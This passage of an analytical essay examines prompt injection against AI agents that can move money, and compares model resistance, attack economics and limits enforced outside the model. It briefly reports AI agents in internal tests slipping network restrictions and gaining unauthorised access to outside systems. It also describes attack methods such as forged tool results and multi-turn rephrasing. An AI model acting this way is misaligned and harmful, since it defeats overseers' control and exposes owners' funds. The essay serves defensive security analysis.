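At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 3.0% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. The chance passes 50% at 347 attempts, which a program could send to a public bot within a day if nothing stopped it.

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, and the difference is largest when there are many attempts.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
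|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high because some targets are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working in one scenario out of fifty and no chance in the rest. Its average success rate is 0.2%, the same as the rate against Opus 5. After 15 attempts it will have worked in about 1.6% of scenarios, and even after 1,000 attempts the figure can't exceed 2%, because repeating the attack never works in the other 49 scenarios.

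Attackers succeed more often when they can change their approach. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* compares single messages with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase after a refusal or build up gradually. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cisco sells security products, and it tested the models without the protections a finished service might add. The figures mainly apply to bots that answer the public, because a web page can't hold a conversation. But someone who writes hostile web pages can also learn from failed attempts, as Louck and colleagues did between rounds of their tests.

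Attempts on different victims are not independent either. A text that works on one agent will often work on others that use the same model, and sometimes on agents that use different models. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the 2025 contest by one of its organisers, gives a transfer rate between models of 15% to 50%. A thief can also rehearse on his own copy of an agent and approach the victim only when he has a text that works. The victim then sees only one attempt, so a limit on the number of messages does not help.

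### When an attack pays

An attack is worth making when its chance of success multiplied by the sum at stake exceeds the cost of the attempt. At a success rate of 0.2%, one attempt would be worth $348 on average against the $174,000 of DRB in Grok's wallet, and $1 against an agent that can spend $500.

The contest gives a rough idea of what an attack costs. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes and received about 272,000 attempts, or 15 cents of prize money for each. At that price, attacking Opus 5 would be profitable whenever the agent could send more than about $75. A thief's costs are probably higher, because many contestants also play for practice or reputation and don't risk arrest. At $5 an attempt, the threshold would rise to $2,500. The $500 agent would then not be worth attacking, but Grok's wallet would still be well worth it.

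An attacker pays once to write and host a hostile web page, and each additional agent that reads it adds almost no cost. If each visit has a 0.2% chance of stealing $3, the page brings in 0.6 cents per visit on average, which could still be profitable with enough visits.

For a carefully developed attack, the main expense may be finding a text that works reliably. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. If a reliable injection cost as much to find, one theft as large as the one from Grok's wallet would bring in about twelve times that amount. A thief limited to $500 per victim would need 28 victims to break even, and would have to rob them before the developer fixed the weakness.

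### Whether a low rate is low enough

Developers who think agents are ready for ordinary use can cite Anthropic's browser tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran with Auto Mode. Without Auto Mode, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The feature scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and it blocks dangerous actions.

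Layers of protection help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If 3.7% of attacks fooled the model and an unrelated check on its actions missed 5% of the bad ones, fewer than 0.2% of attacks would get through. But text that fools the main model may also fool a second model that reads it. Help Net Security notes that layered protections have failed in tests when attackers wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn. A check on actions should be harder to fool than another reading of the text, because disguising the request doesn't change the fact that the payment goes to a stranger.

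For small sums, the developers' case is strong even if some attacks still succeed. Suppose a shopping agent reads 10,000 web pages a year, one page in a thousand contains an attack, and each attack has a 0.2% chance of success. The agent would encounter about ten attacks a year, with about a 2% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agent can spend $500, the expected loss is about $10 a year, which many people would accept for the convenience. If it had access to $174,000, the expected loss would be about $3,400 a year.

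People can accept these figures and still expect prompt injection to remain a permanent problem. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre bases his doubts on how language models work rather than on test results. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which has an interest in selling agents, admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Testing can't show that developers have solved it, because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence doesn't prove that nobody else will. Modern encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, but no comparable argument exists for a language model's resistance to prompt injection.

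The two positions are compatible, because a failure rate that is acceptable for an agent that holds $500 can be unacceptable for one that controls a company's funds. The richest wallets will also attract the most skilled and persistent attackers, and benchmark averages are least reliable for predicting what those attackers can do.

### What a perfectly resistant model would have stopped

A model that followed instructions only from people with authority over it, as far as its software let it identify them, would have refused Freysa's players. It would have made little difference to the other known losses.

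| Case | Would it have prevented the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Yes | Players had no authority to redefine the payment function |
| Shop trials | Partly | It would have rejected orders from an invented board, but customers may haggle |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Probably not | Bankr's software treated the post as the wallet owner's order |
| AIXBT | No | The order came through the operators' dashboard |
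| Lobstar Wilde | No | The agent had lost the record of what it owned |
| 14 Bankr wallets | Unknown | The cause is unknown |
| Step Finance | No | The company blamed compromised devices |
| Binance | Probably not | A script ordered the payments, though the AI tool's part is unexplained |
| Ether taken by a router | No | The router's operator had the private key |
| Link supplied by ChatGPT | Unknown | The model may have met a hidden instruction or simply a well-ranked scam |

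Surprisingly, resistance to prompt injection would not have been enough to stop the Grok theft, the one well-documented prompt injection theft. Grok did what a user asked, and Bankrbot obeyed the account that Bankr's rules treated as the wallet's owner. Even a perfectly resistant Bankrbot would have refused only if its software had supplied the information that strangers could put words into Grok's posts.

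Better resistance to injected instructions would most clearly have saved the prize money that Freysa paid out, which was not stolen. It matters more for attacks that have caused no confirmed losses so far, such as instructions hidden in web pages and false records in an agent's memory. A more resistant agent would ignore the page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. It might still fall for the $3 licence scam, because that page gives a false explanation of an error message, which a model that takes orders only from its owner could still believe.

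## Limits enforced outside the model

An external limit takes effect after the model requests a payment and before the money moves, whatever led to the request. If a wallet can send at most $500 a day, an attacker who completely fools the model can't steal more than $500 a day from it.

A limit that the model only reads is not guaranteed to hold. In one case from *FinVault* (2026), a set of simulated attacks on financial agents, an agent looks up a loan limit of 500,000 and then approves a larger loan because someone posing as an authority persuades it to. Software that checked the loan amount against the limit would have rejected the loan.

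The agent must also be unable to change the rule. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that keeps the rules and keys on a separate machine, where a manipulated agent has no credentials to rewrite them. Human approval likewise protects a payment only if the agent cannot reach the channel that carries the approval.

### Caps, allowlists, time limits and narrow keys

Most of the limits that wallets for agents offer are of four simple types. The wallet provider's server can enforce each type, as can a smart contract that holds the money.

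| Limit | What it checks | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The amount of one payment, or the total over a period | The agent can't make large payments, even genuine ones |
| Allowlist | Whether the recipient is on a fixed list | Somebody has to add every new recipient |
| Time limit | Whether the agent's permission has expired | Long jobs stop until somebody renews it |
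| Narrow signing key | Whether this key may sign this kind of transaction | The agent can't take on new kinds of task |

A cap on single payments does little by itself, because an agent can pay repeatedly. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, therefore keeps running totals for the day, week and month. The totals include pending payments, because otherwise an agent could send several requests at once, each of which would fit under the cap on its own.

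To enforce a cap in dollars, the software also needs the token's price. The price is easy to get for USDC but harder for a thinly traded token such as DRB, and a wrong price makes the cap wrong. Setting the cap in tokens avoids this problem, but the owner then has to adjust it as the token's value changes.

An allowlist suits a firm that pays the same suppliers every month, but not a shopping agent that is supposed to find new shops. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes the general trade-off, in which loose rules let large thefts through and strict ones get in the way of legitimate business. It favours permissions for one narrow task over standing control of a whole wallet.

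A wallet's contract can accept a trading bot's key for trades but not for transfers to outside addresses. If an injection makes the bot request such a transfer, the contract rejects it, as it would if a thief had stolen the key and made the same request.

These checks add little delay. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a server-side check, far less than a model takes to answer. The main drawbacks are refused payments and the work of keeping the rules up to date. Gong argues that limits are valuable because they widen the range of actions an owner can safely delegate.

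### Separating instructions from data: CaMeL

Caps and allowlists apply regardless of what the agent has read. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, instead tracks where each piece of information came from. Willison (2025) explains how it extends his earlier idea of using two models, one that plans the work and never sees text from outsiders, and another that reads that text but has no tools, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

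Suppose again that the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay a supplier's emailed invoice for 200 USDC.

1. The planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the supplier's address and sends the payment.

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to the reading model, which returns an address. Hidden text in the email can make the reading model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.

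3. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, these labels record both the source of a value and who may read it.

4. Before the payment goes out, a policy examines the labels. An address from an email isn't trusted, so the policy refuses the payment unless the address is already on the owner's list or the owner confirms it.

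Willison's original design had no equivalent of the last two steps, so a false address would have gone straight into the payment. The last step also shows that CaMeL still needs an allowlist, though it identifies which payments require one.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how many fewer tasks CaMeL completes when its policies are on. They ran it with two models on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, attempting each task three times. With the policies on, completed runs fell from 32 of 48 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with the other.

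The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished. But with the policies off, only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded against one model and 4 of 382 against the other. Separating planning from reading already provided most of the protection. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the plan never contained the tool call the attacker needed. For example, an agent that has planned to summarise last month's transactions can't send money, whatever the transaction descriptions contain.

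Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own system, Randori, which completed 36 of the 48 runs with one of the same models while its protections were on. Before it reads any outside data, Randori's planner can declare that it will trust a particular value. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

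According to the CaMeL paper, the system can't protect an owner who asks the agent to act on details that an attacker wrote. Businesses routinely act on details written by others, such as the payment details on an invoice. If a thief sends a false invoice from the supplier's real email account, separating instructions from data doesn't help, because the owner has asked the agent to use that data.

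CaMeL also adds computation and work for developers. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an unprotected agent on the median task. Developers have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes its program before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this documentation as a modest, one-time job. Maintaining the policies is harder, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself.

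Some newer designs sacrifice less usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a separate program makes the payment, and only if the request exactly matches the one the policy approved. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. These results come from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and a fixed set of attacks.

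### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026, makes the general argument for external limits. The researchers, from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan, three US universities and elsewhere, compare a model to a program on a computer. An operating system sends each of a program's requests, such as one to open a file, through a small trusted component that allows or refuses it according to a written policy. The system doesn't try to find out whether the program is honest. The researchers want the same arrangement for agents, so that security doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

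They don't oppose training models to resist manipulation, which leaves less for the other defences to catch, but they doubt that it can be enough, partly because attackers have kept defeating such defences. A model also has to interpret what its user wanted, and its interpretation may change when the input changes slightly, whereas a written rule stays the same.

Five principles from computer security apply easily to payments. An agent that pays invoices shouldn't be able to trade (least privilege), and it shouldn't be able to edit its own spending cap (tamper resistance). Every route to the money has to pass through the check (complete mediation). An address from a stranger's email shouldn't silently become a recipient (secure information flow). Finally, designers have to expect that people will misread warnings and set rules wrongly.

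The evidence consists of eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. The researchers find a failure of information flow in all eleven. The attacks leaked data or ran commands, but none took money. Matching a principle to an attack afterwards is easier than building a system that would have stopped it. The researchers also acknowledge that several of their principles lack a working method for agents. For example, nobody knows how to turn "do not share sensitive data" into a rule that software can check exactly, and an agent's needs change with each request.

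Payments are well suited to limits enforced outside the model because amounts and addresses are exact, so software can check them against a rule without understanding language. Only a payment's purpose is as vague as "sensitive data".

A more serious objection is that capable agents will break out of any containment system. In a recent incident, OpenAI agents in internal tests got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. With no outside attacker directing them, they compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers reply that the restrictions had never covered every route, because the service could reach the internet on the agents' behalf.

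That reply is reasonable, but it shows how hard it is to find every route in a large system. A payment check is more likely to cover every route, since it can be a few rules at the one place that signs payments. It fails in the same way if the agent, or an attacker who controls it, can access another signing key.

### APort Vault: the same attacks with and without a check

The largest direct test of a payment check is APort Vault. Uchi Uchibeke, the founder of APort Technologies, ran the test, and the company sells this kind of check. From March to August 2026, members of the public chatted with an AI agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it transfer money against its rules. The bank's money wasn't real, but there was a prize of $500 at Level 3, $1,000 at Level 4 and $5,000 at Level 5.

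| Level | Largest payment | Permitted recipients | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | None |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three | None |
| 3 | $500 | One | Daily cap |
| 4 | $1,000 | One | Caps, and an audit code for each payment |
| 5 | No payments | Nobody | None |

Uchibeke's March report on the live contest compares Level 1, where 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, with Level 5, where none of 879 did and the $5,000 went unclaimed. The comparison shows very little, because the rules at Level 1 allowed payments to anyone and the rules at Level 5 allowed no payments, so any working check would have stopped every attempt at Level 5.

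The later experiment in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is much more informative. It tested the contest's 4,371 usable attacks, from 1,128 sessions, on 14 recent models from eight companies. Each attack ran at the level where its writer had tried it. Each model received every attack as the final message alone and as the whole conversation, and each version ran with and without a fixed check between the model's request and the transfer. Of 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

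Levels 2 to 4 are the ones that matter, because there the agent could pay some recipients but not others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs in which a payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a transfer to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests it examined at these levels. Of those, 148 named a forbidden recipient, and the other 39 had an invalid amount, exceeded a limit or lacked an audit code. Some combinations of model and attack finished only with the check or only without it. Among the 68,970 that finished both ways, the check still reduced forbidden transfers from 105 to zero.

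#### How much the zero proves

The true failure rate can be above zero even when a test finds no failures. If the rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is about 5%, so 3/n is a common upper bound after n attempts without a failure. For 69,297 runs, the bound would be 0.004%. But the runs aren't independent, because one person often wrote many similar attacks and every attack went to 14 models. Uchibeke therefore counts the 790 sessions that the attacks came from, which gives a bound of 0.38% per session. Without the check, 24 of those sessions (3.0%) produced at least one forbidden transfer.

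Even this careful bound is not very relevant to a fixed rule. Software that correctly compares a recipient with a list will refuse a forbidden one every time, however many people try to persuade the model. The limit could still fail through a bug, a wrong entry on the list or a route to the money that bypasses the check. Replaying the contestants' messages was unlikely to reveal such weaknesses, because most contestants were trying to persuade a model, not break the software around it.

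#### A few sessions behind most of the failures

The 140 forbidden transfers came from far fewer discoveries, since one session produced 67 of them and ten sessions produced 90%. The most productive method was to forge a result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients, so that the model treated the recipient as already approved. Contestants made 103 such attempts in eight sessions. Replayed as whole conversations without the check, these attempts led to 111 forbidden transfers on seven of the models. The forged results did not affect the check, because it tested the actual recipient and not the conversation.

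Without the check, only 0.18% of runs ended in a forbidden transfer, and five of the 14 models never made one. One person with a good idea caused nearly half the failures, so these figures are unreliable for predicting future failures. No single attack at these levels worked on more than five models, so switching models might stop a known attack but give little protection against the next one.

At Level 5 the agent's instructions told it to attempt transfers and said that a guard would stop them. Payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the guard and in none of the 20,109 runs with it. This confirms that the guard worked but doesn't show how hard the agent was to fool.

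Uchibeke's commercial interest is less of a concern because he has released the results and the code that counts them, and the main result depends on recorded transfers rather than opinion. A larger limitation is that every message in the test came from an attacker, so the experiment can't show how often the check would refuse an honest customer. The version tested was also slightly stricter at Level 4 than the published one.

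### What limits miss

A thief who knows the cap can stay under it. With a limit of $500 a day, a thief could take $15,000 in a month if nobody noticed. Uchibeke's March report lists this as a weakness of his own check, which judged each payment separately. Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme can enforce promises about cumulative amounts, but a limit on the total only caps how much a thief can take.

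*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested such limits on a simulated blockchain with 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. In one group of attacks, the agent made 20 to 30 trades, each losing a small amount that the rules for a single transaction allowed. Together, the trades lost up to $4,760 in a session with a $5,000 budget.

Ghosh is mainly concerned with trades that go wrong after the check has approved them. The owner of a permitted exchange might change its code, or the owner of a token might raise the fee for selling it. Other traders can exploit the agent's pending order. A fixed allowlist stopped 100 of the 140 harmful scenarios, and all 40 it missed involved a change of this kind.

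Ghosh's remedy attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. If a condition fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. This stopped 131 of the 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of the 120 harmless ones. Each check added 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and raised the network fee. The nine failures were all gradual thefts of the kind just described, which the allowlist stopped, so the two limits together would have stopped every harmful scenario. Ghosh wrote both the scenarios and the defence, so real attackers would probably find other attacks.

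An approved recipient can also receive money for the wrong purpose. In APort Vault, all 25,370 runs in which a payment passed the check began with a message from someone attacking the bank. The money went to permitted recipients, but nobody judged whether they should have received it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, has the same limitation. In its banking tests it refused every request to pay the attacker, but its rule accepts anyone who already appears in the account's transaction history, so it would allow a second payment to a supplier who sends the same invoice twice.

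Finally, people configure limits badly. In AESP, an agent can have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it, so one loose policy that someone forgot to remove overrides all the strict ones. Google's AP2 sample agent with an empty list of constraints is a similar case, as is the block on Grok that Bankr lost in a rewrite.

The software that applies the limits can have errors too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an outsider's text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer string. An auditor found that Ghosh's first version counted the amount sent instead of the amount received, so a token's owner could divert part of a payment as a fee. Such errors are easier to fix than a model's judgement because a developer can test for the exact failure after every change.

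### Testing the limits on the known cases

For comparison, the table applies Bankr's current default limit of $500 a day to each case, along with an allowlist that doesn't include the person who received the money.

| Case | Value taken | Most that could go in a day under a $500 cap | Effect of the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet, March 2025 | About $8,000 | $500 | Stops it |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | About $174,000 | $500 | Stops it |
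| AIXBT | $106,200 | $500, if the intruder can't raise the cap | Stops it, if the intruder can't edit the list |
| 14 Bankr wallets | $150,000 to $440,000 | $7,000, unless the thief had the wallets' own keys | Stops it, with the same exception |
| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 at market price | $500 | Stops it, along with every other gift to a stranger |

With a limit of $500 a day, the May 2026 theft of $174,000 would have taken 348 days of public posts, each with an announcement from Bankrbot. An allowlist would have prevented the theft, but nobody at xAI was managing the wallet to write one. For a wallet without an administrator, the sensible default is an empty allowlist, which permits no payments and would interrupt nobody's business. Bankr's original block on Grok's account had much the same effect.

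Other limits would have been less effective. If Gerard is right that the membership token arrived on 3 May, the theft followed within about a day, so an expiry date on the new permissions would have helped only if they expired very quickly. CaMeL probably would not have prevented the theft, because its planning model would have received Grok's post as the owner's request.

A cap or an allowlist would have worked equally well against the first theft from Grok's wallet, in March 2025.

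AIXBT needed its wallet only for building model portfolios, so a key that allowed trades but not withdrawals would have stopped the transfer without interfering with that work. The wallet's contract would have had to enforce this restriction, because the intruder controlled the agent's dashboard and might have switched off a rule stored there.

Which limits could have protected the 14 Bankr wallets depends on how the thief got access, which is unknown. Limits in Bankr's software would apply if the thief manipulated Bankrbot or stole customers' access keys to the service. If the thief had the wallets' private keys, only a limit in a wallet contract could have worked. Such a limit was also the only kind that could have protected the ether that a dishonest router took from the researchers' bait wallet.

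The attackers at Step Finance and Binance reached the systems that sign payments, so a useful limit would have had to operate there or in the wallets. A company rarely needs to move its whole reserve at once, so Step Finance could have accepted a low daily cap on its treasury with little disruption. The choice is harder for Binance because its customers withdraw large sums every day. A cap low enough to substantially reduce a $6.3 billion theft might delay genuine withdrawals during a market panic.

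A cap works equally well against mistakes. Lobstar Wilde meant to give away about $320, which a $500 cap would have allowed. The software would have refused the transfer of 52 million tokens without any information about the crash or the lost memory. An allowlist would have been the wrong limit for this agent because its owner was content to let it give money to strangers.

No payment limit suits Freysa, since the game was meant to pay whoever persuaded the model. In the shop trials, a price limit in software that stopped sales below cost would have blocked the $5 MacBooks and the $50 of store credit for $1, while still letting customers haggle over the markup.
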